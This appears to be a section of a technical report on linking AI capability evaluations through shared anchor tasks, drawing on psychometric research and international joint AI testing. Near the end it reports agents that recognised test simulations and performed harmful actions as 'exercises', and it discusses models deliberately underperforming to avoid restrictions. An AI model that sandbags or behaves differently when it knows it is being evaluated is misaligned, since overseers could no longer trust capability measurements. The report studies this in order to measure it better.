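In the opening example, developers A and B ran the same ten anchors, which were on average 0.8 logits harder on A's scale than on B's. If the difference had been exactly 0.8 for every anchor, one anchor would have been enough to link the suites. In practice, the difference varies between anchors. For example, if B's models were especially good at reading compiled code, the difference might be 1.5 for an anchor that requires this skill and 0.2 for another. A different set of ten anchors would therefore have given a different average.

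Write dᵢ for anchor i's difficulty on A's scale minus its difficulty on B's, and s for the standard deviation of these differences. If the k anchors are independent draws from a large pool of suitable tasks, the variance of their sum is ks². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k², which leaves s²/k. The standard error of the link is the square root:

linking error ≈ s/√k

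With s = 0.6 logits, the formula gives these errors and 95% intervals for the gap of 0.8:

| Anchors | Linking error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 to 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.43 to 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.54 to 1.06 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.99 |

Ten anchors are enough to show that B's model is more capable than A's, but they leave the size of its lead uncertain. A gap of 0.43 to 1.17 logits means that its odds of solving a given task are about 1.5 to 3.2 times those of A's model. In practice A and B would also have to estimate s from the same ten anchors, which would widen the interval slightly, to between 0.37 and 1.23 logits. Halving the error takes four times as many anchors.

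The value of 0.6 for s is only an illustration, and the number of anchors needed depends heavily on s. In the previous section's example, ten anchors gave an error of 0.45, which implies an s of about 1.4. With that s, the 95% interval around 0.8 would include zero, and it would take about 56 anchors to match the precision that ten give at s = 0.6. Developers therefore can't take a number from the school literature without first measuring s. A custodian could roughly estimate s by running several openly available models on a large set of candidate tasks, although s might be higher for models from different companies that use their own scaffolds.

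The same reasoning can explain Vale's two questions. When researchers generate answers from an IRT model, each common question has the same true difficulty for both groups, so the dᵢ vary only because each group is a finite sample. If 1,000 simulated people in each group answer a question and half get it right, each difficulty estimate is off by about 0.06 logits and the difference between the two groups' estimates by about 0.09. Two anchors then give a linking error of 0.06, less than half the error from 20 anchors at s = 0.6.

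Weber and colleagues simulated answers to tests of 20 to 80 questions, with between 5% and 25% of the questions shared. Adding anchors helped less as their share grew, and larger samples of people reduced the number of anchors required. People and anchors can replace each other in simulated data because all the disagreement between anchors is noise. This works only up to a point in real data, because the disagreement that remains in large samples comes from the questions themselves.

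Lu, Haberman and colleagues (2015), in *Use of Jackknifing to Evaluate Effects of Anchor Item Selection on Equating*, examined this remaining error in two sets of real test data. Jackknifing means leaving out some of the data, recalculating the result and seeing how far it moves. They found that the choice of anchors could have rather large effects, which did not disappear as the number of test takers grew. They expected smaller effects with more anchors. AI developers could use the same check without new runs. If leaving out one task moved B's model from 1.8 to 1.4 on A's scale, readers would know that the comparison depended on that task.

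### Difficulty and content

Cook and Eignor give the usual advice, which is to make the anchors a small copy of the test. Following it strictly would mean including some very easy and very hard questions, but several studies found that test makers can leave those out.

Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, compared a small copy of the test with anchors whose difficulties were less spread out. The narrower anchors did about as well on both bias and random error. Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues (2012), in *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, derived from several IRT models that anchors made of medium-difficulty questions would correlate best with the whole test. *The Effects of Different Types of Anchor Tests on Observed Score Equating* (2009) found similarly, in real data, that middle-difficulty anchors generally gave more accurate links, with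 a few exceptions.

Medium-difficulty questions separate test takers better than questions that nearly everyone gets right or nearly everyone gets wrong. An anchor block therefore does not need the test's easiest and hardest questions, as long as its average difficulty matches the test's. The advantage of such a block over a small copy of the test seems modest, and is mainly that test makers don't have to find very hard questions they can safely share. Developers of a dangerous-capability suite might therefore be able to keep the most hazardous tasks out of the shared block, provided the medium tasks are not already too easy for the models under test.

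Differences in content are harder to tolerate. Lin, Dorans and Weeks (2016), in *Linking Composite Scores*, studied tests that measured more than one skill and were built to different content plans. They concluded that test makers should avoid equating such tests, and that an inadequate anchor is likely to add further bias. Two developers' suites very likely also measure more than one skill and follow different content plans.

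In *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker (2015) tested anchor blocks on four licensing and certification exams with 35 to 100 questions. Some blocks matched the exam's mix of topics, some roughly matched it, and some came almost entirely from a single topic. The results suggest that strict matching may be unnecessary if an exam measures one overall ability, and that using every common question may work better than selecting a small balanced set.

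But they formed their two groups by splitting one set of candidates at random. Groups formed this way have the same strengths and weaknesses on average, so even a badly unbalanced anchor would show no large difference between them. An unbalanced anchor becomes a problem when one group leads by more in some topics than in others, as one would expect of models from different companies.

In the earlier example of two cyber suites, suppose half the tasks in each suite concern web attacks and half concern network attacks. B's model leads by 1.2 logits on web tasks and by 0.4 on network tasks, so its overall lead is 0.8. If eight of ten anchors are web tasks, the expected estimate of that lead is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.04, which is 0.24 too high. This error is larger than the random error from ten anchors, and it stays the same if the anchor block grows to 100 tasks in the same proportions.

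Choosing five anchors of each kind removes this bias and also reduces the random error. In the example, the two skills lie 0.4 logits either side of the average, which accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.36 when s is 0.6. Fixing the mix of skills leaves only the other 0.20, so the error with ten anchors falls from 0.19 to 0.14. Without fixing the mix, the custodian would need about 18 anchors to reduce the error to 0.14. But to fix it, the custodian would have to know which skills the two companies' own tasks require, and the companies may not want to reveal that.

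### Runs, scenarios and the cost of long tasks

Extra runs reduce only the random variation within each task, so they soon stop helping. Suppose that s would be 0.6 with unlimited runs, and that both models solve each anchor about half the time. After n runs per model, each estimate of a model's log-odds on one task has a variance of about 4/n, so the difference between two models has a variance of 8/n. The linking error becomes

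√((0.36 + 8/n)/k)

With ten anchors, the error is 0.34 at 10 runs per task, 0.21 at 100 and 0.19 at 1,000. Going from 100 runs per task to 1,000 takes ten times as many runs and lowers the error by only 0.02. Ten anchors at 100 runs each take 1,000 runs in total. A developer that spread those 1,000 runs over 40 anchors, at 25 runs each, would get an error of 0.13.

This matters most for long agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools. The larger of the two budgets in the UK AI Security Institute test that OpenAI cites is 100 million tokens per run, so 1,000 runs would use up to 100 billion tokens for each model. If computing power is the main limit, it is better to run many tasks a few times each. But somebody also has to build those tasks, and building a realistic network with flaws in the right places takes far more work than writing an exam question.

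The rule of 20 is also harder to apply when tasks are long. Weber and colleagues point out that if a test has only 30 or so demanding questions, 20 anchors would outnumber the unshared questions, which defeats the purpose of having different tests. Anthropic's 2025 suite had 23 private hacking challenges, so adding 20 anchors would have nearly doubled it.

One way to share fewer tasks with each company is to link the suites in a chain. A and B could share one block of anchors, and B and C another. Weber and colleagues note that leaked questions affect such chains less, since no single set of anchors appears in every test. But the errors of the two links accumulate. If each link has an error of 0.19 and the errors are independent, the comparison between A and C has an error of 0.19 × √2, or 0.27, the same as a direct link with only five anchors.

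Test makers can also save work by building several questions on one scenario, such as five objectives inside the same simulated company network. These aren't five independent anchors. A model that handles that network's software well will probably do better than expected on all five. If each scenario has m questions, and the dᵢ within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

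(s²/k) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 questions in four scenarios of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor in brackets is 3, so the error rises from 0.13 to 0.23 and the 20 questions are worth about seven independent ones. The correlation may be higher still when a model must finish one stage of an attack to reach the next, because a failure at the first stage counts as a failure at all the later ones. Starting some runs from later stages would lower the correlation, although the stages would still share a network. Developers that report the number of anchors should also report the number of scenarios.

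### Tasks that every model passes or fails

If a model solves a task in every run, its estimated log-odds of success on that task are infinite. If both models being compared do so, the task doesn't help estimate the gap between them. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how quickly this can happen to a whole set of tasks.

Tasks that a model almost always or almost never solves also need more runs. The variance of a log-odds estimate is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of runs and p is the success rate. Matching the precision of 100 runs on a task that a model solves half the time takes about 530 runs on one that it solves 95% of the time and about 2,500 on one that it solves 99% of the time.

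Discarding such tasks after seeing the results can bias the link. If B's model solves three anchors every time and A's model solves them half the time, dropping those anchors would remove the tasks on which B's lead is largest and make B's model look less capable than it is. A joint calculation from the raw counts of successes and failures can include them, but averaging log-odds cannot. Either way, the developers should agree on how to handle such tasks before anyone runs them.

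Anchors of medium difficulty for this year's models may be too easy for next year's, so a custodian who chose a narrow range of difficulty would have to replace the anchors sooner. The exam studies that favour medium difficulty don't have this problem, because students' ability changes little from year to year.

### Anchors near a decision threshold

A developer may care more about whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards than about the exact distance between two models. Benton and Carroll found that average accuracy can be misleading in such cases. The ranking of methods by their errors at 20% and 80% of the maximum mark differed noticeably from the ranking across the whole range, especially at 20%, where there were few candidates. Methods that assume a straight-line relationship between the two tests did worse there because the real relationship curved.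 They advise calculating the error at the scores where people will make decisions.

For an anchor block, this favours tasks whose difficulty is close to the threshold. In the one-parameter model, the information from a single run is p(1 − p), which is greatest when difficulty equals ability. For a model exactly at the threshold, a task 1 logit away gives 79% as much information as a task at the threshold, a task 2 logits away 42%, and a task 3 logits away 18%. Anchors near the threshold also make the comparison depend less on the assumption that the gap between the two scales is the same at every difficulty. But models far above or below the threshold will pass or fail nearly all of these anchors.

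How many anchors are enough depends on how close the model is to the threshold. In the opening example, B's model stood at 1.8 on A's scale. Suppose A requires extra safeguards at 1.5, and B wants to apply the same standard. With s = 0.6 and ten anchors, the 95% interval for B's model runs from 1.43 to 2.17, so B can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold. With 20 anchors, the interval runs from 1.54 to 2.06, just above the threshold. If the threshold were 1.0, five anchors would be enough.

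## The 1986 US reading results and the effect of moving questions

An anchor links two tests only if test takers of equal ability find it equally hard in both. AI tests can break this condition in their own ways, but a well-documented failure occurred in NAEP, the federal survey of American students' knowledge. In 1986, NAEP reused many of its 1984 reading questions in rearranged booklets, and the results suggested that children had suddenly become much worse readers.

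### The fall in scores and the search for a cause

At the time, NAEP tested about 100,000 students aged 9, 13 and 17. Its 1984 results had shown reading improving since 1971 and levelling off in the 1980s. When staff compiled the 1986 results in 1987, they found that average scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped steeply. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, quotes NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, calling the figures "unbelievable". Lapointe thought everyone would have noticed a real decline of that size. Scores for 13-year-olds and in other subjects looked normal. Neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar drop.

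NAEP held back a report on reading trends that it had planned to publish in September 1987. Its staff considered the statistical methods, the sampling, the types of question and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing and might have upset some students. Lapointe called all of these "blind alleys". In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, a technical report from the organisation that ran the survey, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out an effect from changes in the assessment itself, but had no data to estimate it.

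The US Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. According to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988), most of the panel concluded that changes in the test's design and administration had caused the fall. NAEP had tested students 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had asked them more background questions. The gap between low and high scorers had widened, so the panel suspected that the changes had mainly hurt weaker readers. It also thought the 1984 average for 17-year-olds might have been too high, because stricter graduation rules may have led some weaker students to drop out before NAEP could test them.

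One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented. She argued that the decline was real and came from changes in curriculum and teaching. For example, schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to sound out words, and this may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a fall in two years. The gap between low and high scorers had widened, but this could not show which of them was right, because weak readers would lose the most under Chall's explanation too.

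### What NAEP had changed

*Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, a 2008 report by Mazzeo and von Davier, who had worked on NAEP, lists four sets of changes.

| | 1984 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | In their original blocks | Many of the same passages and questions, but in new blocks, with different neighbours and positions |
| Other subjects in the booklet | Writing | Mathematics and science, plus computing, history and literature at age 17 |
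| Timing | Shorter blocks | One or two minutes more per block, with more questions to answer |
| Appearance | Students circled an answer | Students filled in an oval; ink colour and line length also differed |

None of these changes looks serious on its own, and NAEP had taken some precautions. Kolen notes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, a paper for the National Research Council, that the 1982, 1984 and 1986 assessments all included special samples of students whom NAEP tested under conditions similar to earlier ones. The remaining differences were evidently still large enough to affect the results.

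### The 1988 experiment

In 1988, NAEP drew two random samples of students at each age to measure the combined effect. One sample took the test with the 1984 booklets and procedures, and the other with those of 1986. Random sampling made the groups equal in ability on average, so any gap beyond chance had to come from the differences in booklets and procedures.

The gaps ranged from 2 to 8 points on NAEP's scale, or from 0.05 to 0.22 standard deviations. Mazzeo and von Davier put the gap at 0.22 for age 17 and 0.16 for age 13, so the 0.05 gap must be for age 9. These are large effects for a survey of this kind. Between 1984 and 1999, NAEP gave identical trend booklets each time, and the average reading scores of 13- and 17-year-olds never changed by more than 0.08 standard deviations from one assessment to the next.

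The experiment also made it possible to correct the 1986 results. Write e for the effect of the new format on average scores. The change that NAEP first saw between 1984 and 1986 was then

observed change = real change + e

The gap between the two 1988 samples estimates e, and subtracting it leaves the real change if the format had the same effect in both years. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) gives the full analysis. According to the summary in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Chall was partly right, since some of the decline was real, but the curriculum is hard to blame for a decline that reversed within two years.

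According to Beaton and colleagues, the observed scores of 13-year-olds rose slightly, but after the correction their real performance fell slightly. The format must therefore have raised their scores, while it lowered those of 17-year-olds. Lapointe had treated the normal-looking result at age 13 as a sign that something was wrong with the data for the other ages. The age-13 data seem to have been wrong too, and looked normal only because the format effect roughly cancelled out a small real decline.

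Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again withheld the 1986 scores. The experiment compared two complete packages, so it could not separate the effects of question order, timing, the other subjects and printing. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributes the drop only "in part" to changes in order and context. For 9-year-olds, the format effect of about 2 points also seems too small to explain much of the fall that had alarmed NAEP's staff.

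### Why the questions alone could not reveal the problem

In the one-parameter IRT model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal θ − b, the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Suppose a new booklet makes every anchor c logits harder. The log-odds become

θ − (b + c) = (θ − c) − b

The left side describes students of unchanged ability who face harder questions, and the right side describes students whose ability has fallen by c and who face the old questions. The two sides are equal for every student and every anchor, so an analyst can't tell from the anchor answers which happened. An analyst who assumes that the anchors kept their old difficulties will report that ability fell by c.

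Shifting a single question has a different effect from shifting all of them. In the table below, students with a constant ability of 0.5 take the same five anchors in an old booklet and in two possible new ones. The first new booklet makes every anchor 0.2 logits harder, and the second makes only the middle anchor harder, by 1 logit.

| Original difficulty | Old booklet | All five 0.2 harder | Middle one 1.0 harder |
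|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 73% | 69% | 73% |
| 0.0 | 62% | 57% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 38% | 33% | 38% |

In both new booklets the average log-odds fall by 0.2, so a link based on the average puts the students' ability at 0.3 instead of the correct 0.5. When only the middle anchor has changed, it stands out from the others, so the analyst can drop it and recover the correct value.

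When all five anchors have changed equally, none stands out. The linking error formula in the previous section, s/√k, also misses the change, because s measures how much the changes differ between anchors and is zero when they are identical. The analyst would report an error of zero for an estimate that is 0.2 logits too low. Adding more anchors in the same new booklet would not help.

Comparing anchors with one another can make the estimate worse if most of them shift together. If four of the five become 0.25 logits harder and the fifth stays the same, the fifth looks like the faulty one. Dropping it moves the estimate from 0.3 to 0.25, further from the true value.

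The Center for Assessment's *Using P-Value Statistics to Determine the Believability of Equating Results* (2024) recommends a simple check for American states. For each question that two years' tests share, the state records how far the question moved and how much the percentage of correct answers changed. It then calculates the average of each and the standard deviation of the changes in percentage correct. A question whose result changed far more than the others' deserves a closer look. If most of the questions moved towards the end of the test, the move may have contributed to a general fall in scores, though these records can't show by how much.

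A question can become easier or harder even if its position in the test stays the same. Kolen describes a question about acid rain that NAEP used in science assessments from 1978 to 1988. It became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because students knew more science. Comparing anchors with each other can catch this, since news coverage of acid rain would have had little effect on most other science questions.

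### Position effects in later tests

Later research confirms that position matters. Ong (2019), in *Are All Cognitive Items Equally Prone to Position Effects?*, gave two groups of students the same questions in different orders, on two tests with no consequences for the students. On both tests, questions became harder the later they came. The effect was stronger for long questions and for easy ones, which is another reason to avoid very easy anchors.

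The same problem appears on a much larger scale in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. PISA gives students different booklets at random, so the average score should be about the same for every booklet. According to Mazzeo and von Davier, the booklet averages in each of the first three rounds differed by far more than chance would explain in virtually every country. These differences were detectable only because random assignment gave different formats to groups of equal ability, as in NAEP's 1988 experiment.

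The questions that link PISA's rounds were subject to this effect. The same 28 reading questions appeared in 2000, 2003 and 2006. In 2000, any questions before them in the booklet were also about reading, but in 2003 some students reached them after science or mathematics. PISA's statisticians calculate a correction for each booklet from international data and apply it in every country, but the size of the effect varies considerably between countries. A country where position matters more than average therefore receives too small a correction.

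Nobody knows how much this distorts PISA's trends. Mazzeo and von Davier found that between 2003 and 2006, average reading scores in 8 of 38 countries moved by more than any change they had seen in NAEP's reading results. The largest change was 0.27 standard deviations. Some of these changes may be real, since a country with a centralised school system can reform it faster than the United States can. The context effects in the Georgia trial described earlier were about as large as the gaps in NAEP's 1988 experiment. Effects of 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations therefore seem plausible for changes of this kind, and the direction can differ between groups.

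### Intact blocks and bridge studies

After 1986, NAEP began to assume that any change might matter unless evidence showed that it did not. The 1990 report stated the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and the National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) still describes this maxim as a guiding rule for NAEP.

NAEP keeps its questions in fixed blocks and repeats whole blocks from one assessment to the next. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008), a page of its technical documentation, describes estimates of difficulty as "context-bound", meaning that they hold only for the arrangement in which NAEP obtained them. This is stricter than the usual view in IRT, which is that a question's difficulty stays the same wherever the question appears. Because the estimates are context-bound, the National Research Council's design for embedding national questions in state tests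 used complete NAEP blocks. Mazzeo and von Davier advised PISA to keep each block's timing, presentation, position in the booklet and questions constant.

NAEP also split into a main assessment, which can follow changes in what schools teach, and a long-term trend assessment, which repeated the same booklets and procedures for years. This repetition made the trend assessment more stable, but its content became increasingly dated.

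When NAEP has to change a format, it runs a bridge study, modelled on the 1988 experiment, in which randomly assigned groups take either the old or the new version during the same period. The link between the versions then depends on the groups being equivalent rather than on the assumption that the questions kept their difficulty. A bridge study can therefore measure a shift that affects every anchor equally, which can't be detected by comparing the anchors with one another.

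Bridge studies need large samples because the shifts are small. With n students in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about √(2/n) standard deviations. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, each group needs about 3,100 students. An interval twice as wide needs about 770. Real studies need more, because these figures assume simple random samples and students from the same school resemble one another.

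A bridge study can also fail to correct the results of particular groups. Mazzeo and von Davier point out that PISA could probably afford one only for all countries combined. If a new format lowered scores by 0.1 standard deviations in one country and raised them by 0.1 in another, the combined estimate of the format's effect would be zero and both countries' trends would be wrong. NAEP's results at ages 13 and 17 suggest that such opposite effects occur.

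NAEP used a bridge study in 2004, when it stopped mixing subjects in its trend booklets. Some students took the old format, in which science or writing blocks came before some of the reading and mathematics questions. NAEP kept those blocks only to preserve the context for the questions that followed. It replaced science and writing blocks only at the end of a booklet, where the change could not affect answers to earlier questions.

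## International joint tests that ran the same AI tasks in different institutes

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the same questions to the same AI model. Their first results on one test differed by more than 5 percentage points, a difference that had to come from how each institute ran the test. Developers that shared an anchor block would face the same problem, made harder because their models also differ.

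The three institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in late 2025. The network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of each institute's roles, found no later exercise.

### The 2024 pilot

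The pilot used Llama-3.1 405B, an openly available model, and public benchmarks that were already too easy for it, because the aim was to compare methods. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams shared code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

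A few percentage points make a large difference to the odds when scores are near 100%. Singapore's correction amounts to about 1 logit, more than the 0.8 that separated the two developers' models in the opening example. The remaining gap between the American and British scores is about 0.4 logits.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the Singaporean and UK teams used basic instructions. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. Debugging can't remove this kind of difference, because each team ran the test as it intended.

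### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine members took part, not including the United States.

In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated tasks and judged the results. The cybersecurity part more closely resembles several developers sharing one anchor block. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the EU AI Office and Australia all ran tests on two open models, labelled E and F. The tests used 40 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark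 and 79 generally easier ones from Intercode.

The institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python code and commands in bash, a standard text interface for controlling a computer. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. Then they divided the settings among themselves and changed one at a time.

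| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Prompt | Two versions with added reasoning instructions | Not significant |
| Tools | Python or bash tool removed | Not significant, but token use rose |

Seah and colleagues present these results by model, benchmark and setting rather than by institute. The exercise therefore shows how much particular settings affect the results, but not how closely the results from three institutes match when all three try to run the same test.

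The small effects are encouraging, but some of them depended on generous conditions. When the institutes removed the Python tool, Python was still installed on the machine, and the agents learned to run it through bash. On Intercode, this workaround multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. Under a tight token limit, removing the tool might have sharply reduced their success rates.

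The temperature result shows that two models can have the same setting on paper without being under the same conditions. Model F's configuration also restricted which words it could choose from, which probably protected it at high temperatures. Model E had no such restriction, and its average Intercode score was about 39% lower at a temperature of 1.15 than at 0.55. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.)

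Faults in the test environment also affected the models unequally. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when its name was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults. A broken anchor may therefore penalise some models more than others, so a custodian should check that each anchor is solvable in every developer's environment.

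### What context means for a model

Starting each task in a fresh session avoids the effects that neighbouring questions had in the 1986 NAEP results. But if a developer puts several tasks into one conversation, the model can still read the earlier ones, and it may reuse a method that worked or get distracted by a failed attempt. Files left on a shared test machine can have the same effect. The simplest rule for anchors is to use a new session and a clean machine for every attempt.

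The rest of a model's context is whatever the developer builds around the task. Safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests can affect its score more than anything in the 2025 exercise did. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, for example, refusals may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 1.7 logits (the difference between 63% and 90%), about twice the gap in the opening example.

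The choice of grader also affects results. In the fraud and leakage tests, two AI models judged the agents' behaviour alongside human annotators. One model's judgements differed from the humans' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. If developers graded their own anchors with different AI judges, the link between their results would also reflect the difference between the judges. Some tasks can be checked mechanically, for example by testing whether a captured password is correct. For the rest, one body should grade every developer's transcripts.

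### How much the scaffold matters

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts by AI agents on tasks from 22 benchmarks. It estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent each benchmark's ranking would be under other conditions. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored at least 0.94, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. When the same models were run with two scaffolds, agreement between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks.

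Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from testing so few scaffolds.

The same reasoning applies to anchors. If both developers use one shared scaffold, its average effect on all models cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the extra help or harm that it gives each particular model. Write t for the standard deviation of that extra effect and m for the number of shared scaffolds. Two models are involved, so it enters the variance of the gap between them twice:

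error in the gap ≈ √(s²/k + 2t²/m)

If s, which measures how much the gap varies between anchors, is 0.6 and t is an illustrative 0.3, ten anchors in one scaffold give an error of 0.46. Increasing the number of anchors to forty reduces the error only to 0.43, whereas running the same ten anchors in each of three scaffolds reduces it to 0.31. Using three scaffolds also takes fewer runs than using forty anchors and exposes a quarter as many secret tasks.

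A custodian would have to measure t, and the evidence on its size conflicts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. This nine-to-one ratio in variance means that a typical scaffold effect was still a third as large as a typical difference between models. But these scaffolds clearly mattered less than those in many other comparisons. They mainly changed how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

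Scaffolds have larger effects when teams design them to get high scores. On another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The difference is about 0.4 logits, or half the gap in the opening example. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, and found that a model's best and worst scaffolds typically differed by 15.6 percentage points. One company submitted the same named scaffold and model three times, and the scores ranged from 40% to 63%. According to the paper, such comparisons can't separate the scaffold's effect from that of its makers' effort.

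Small tests can exaggerate these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 27 percentage points. But the test had only 15 tasks, and repeating it under identical settings moved another model's score by 13 points.

Scaffolds may also matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent research, lists scores in different scaffolds from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The spread also shrinks in logits, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the higher scores alone don't explain the change. However, the second range combines two versions of Opus, and the Claude Code result shows that Opus 4.5 could still gain a good deal on harder tasks.

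### Token budgets and repeated attempts

A token limit that is ample for one generation of models may be too small for the next. Doubling the limit barely helped the two models in the 2025 exercise. Model E reached the 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it mostly used its tokens repeating itself. UK AISI notes that this was common until recently, because models lost track of their progress and could not recover from mistakes.

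McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six newer models on five benchmarks and added UK AISI's results from two sets of hacking tasks. They found that larger token budgets substantially improved performance in several fields, and that newer models usually gained more. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a change in time horizon, which is the expert working time of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model on hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

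Giving two developers the same token budget therefore doesn't show how far apart their models are, because two models may score alike at 2.5 million tokens and very differently at 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which doesn't necessarily require separate runs at each budget. In the 2025 exercise, the institutes recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, then counted how many attempts would have succeeded under smaller limits. A custodian could do the same with one set of long runs, though a model might work differently if it knew its budget was small.

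Joint tests also need a rule for how many attempts a model gets and what feedback it receives between them. In the 2025 exercise, Model E had both successes and failures in its ten attempts on 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F did on 57%. Counting a task as solved after any success would therefore give much higher scores than averaging the attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run, and repeated submission improved performance on every benchmark where they tried it. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on a test of expert knowledge and on SWE-Bench Pro.

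The right amount of feedback depends on the danger the anchor represents. Correctness feedback is fairly realistic for cyber tasks because someone attacking a computer network often learns at once whether an attack worked, whereas someone following a biological procedure may wait days for a result that is hard to interpret. A single rule for the whole block would make either the cyber tasks or the biology tasks less realistic, so the custodian should probably set feedback by subject and keep it the same for every developer.

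### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the 2025 exercise, two agents each ran 156 English tasks on fraud and leaks. One appeared to know it was in a simulation in at least two cases, and the other in at least five. For example, an agent created a fake identity for an official application and called this an exercise. Some agents carried out a harmful action while warning against doing so in the real world. Seah and colleagues attribute much of this to unrealistic tools, such as a simulated GitHub search that did not accept the website's usual commands.

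These counts include only cases where a model's words showed that it recognised the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this remains an open research problem. It advises evaluators to report any recognition they see and discuss how it may affect the results.

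Recognising the anchors could raise or lower a model's score. The model may refuse less and solve more dangerous tasks if it treats them as unreal, or deliberately underperform if it predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions. If recognition changes the log-odds of A's model by r_A and of B's by r_B, the measured gap between them is wrong by r_B − r_A. The gap stays correct if both models lose 0.3 logits, but if only B's model does, a true gap of 0.8 appears as 0.5. Comparing the anchors with one another would not reveal this error, just as comparing NAEP questions would not reveal a shift that affects them all equally.

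A secret block written by outsiders will probably differ from its host suite in style, such as wording, file layout or how answers are submitted. A developer can test whether this matters by rewriting some of its own tasks in the anchors' style and running both versions. This doesn't require large random groups, as NAEP's bridge studies do, because a model can take both versions with no memory of the first. If the model scores the same on both, the style probably isn't distorting the link. The model may still recognise both versions as tests and hold back on both, and the developer's whole suite would then understate what it can do.

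### A fixed setup or each developer's best effort

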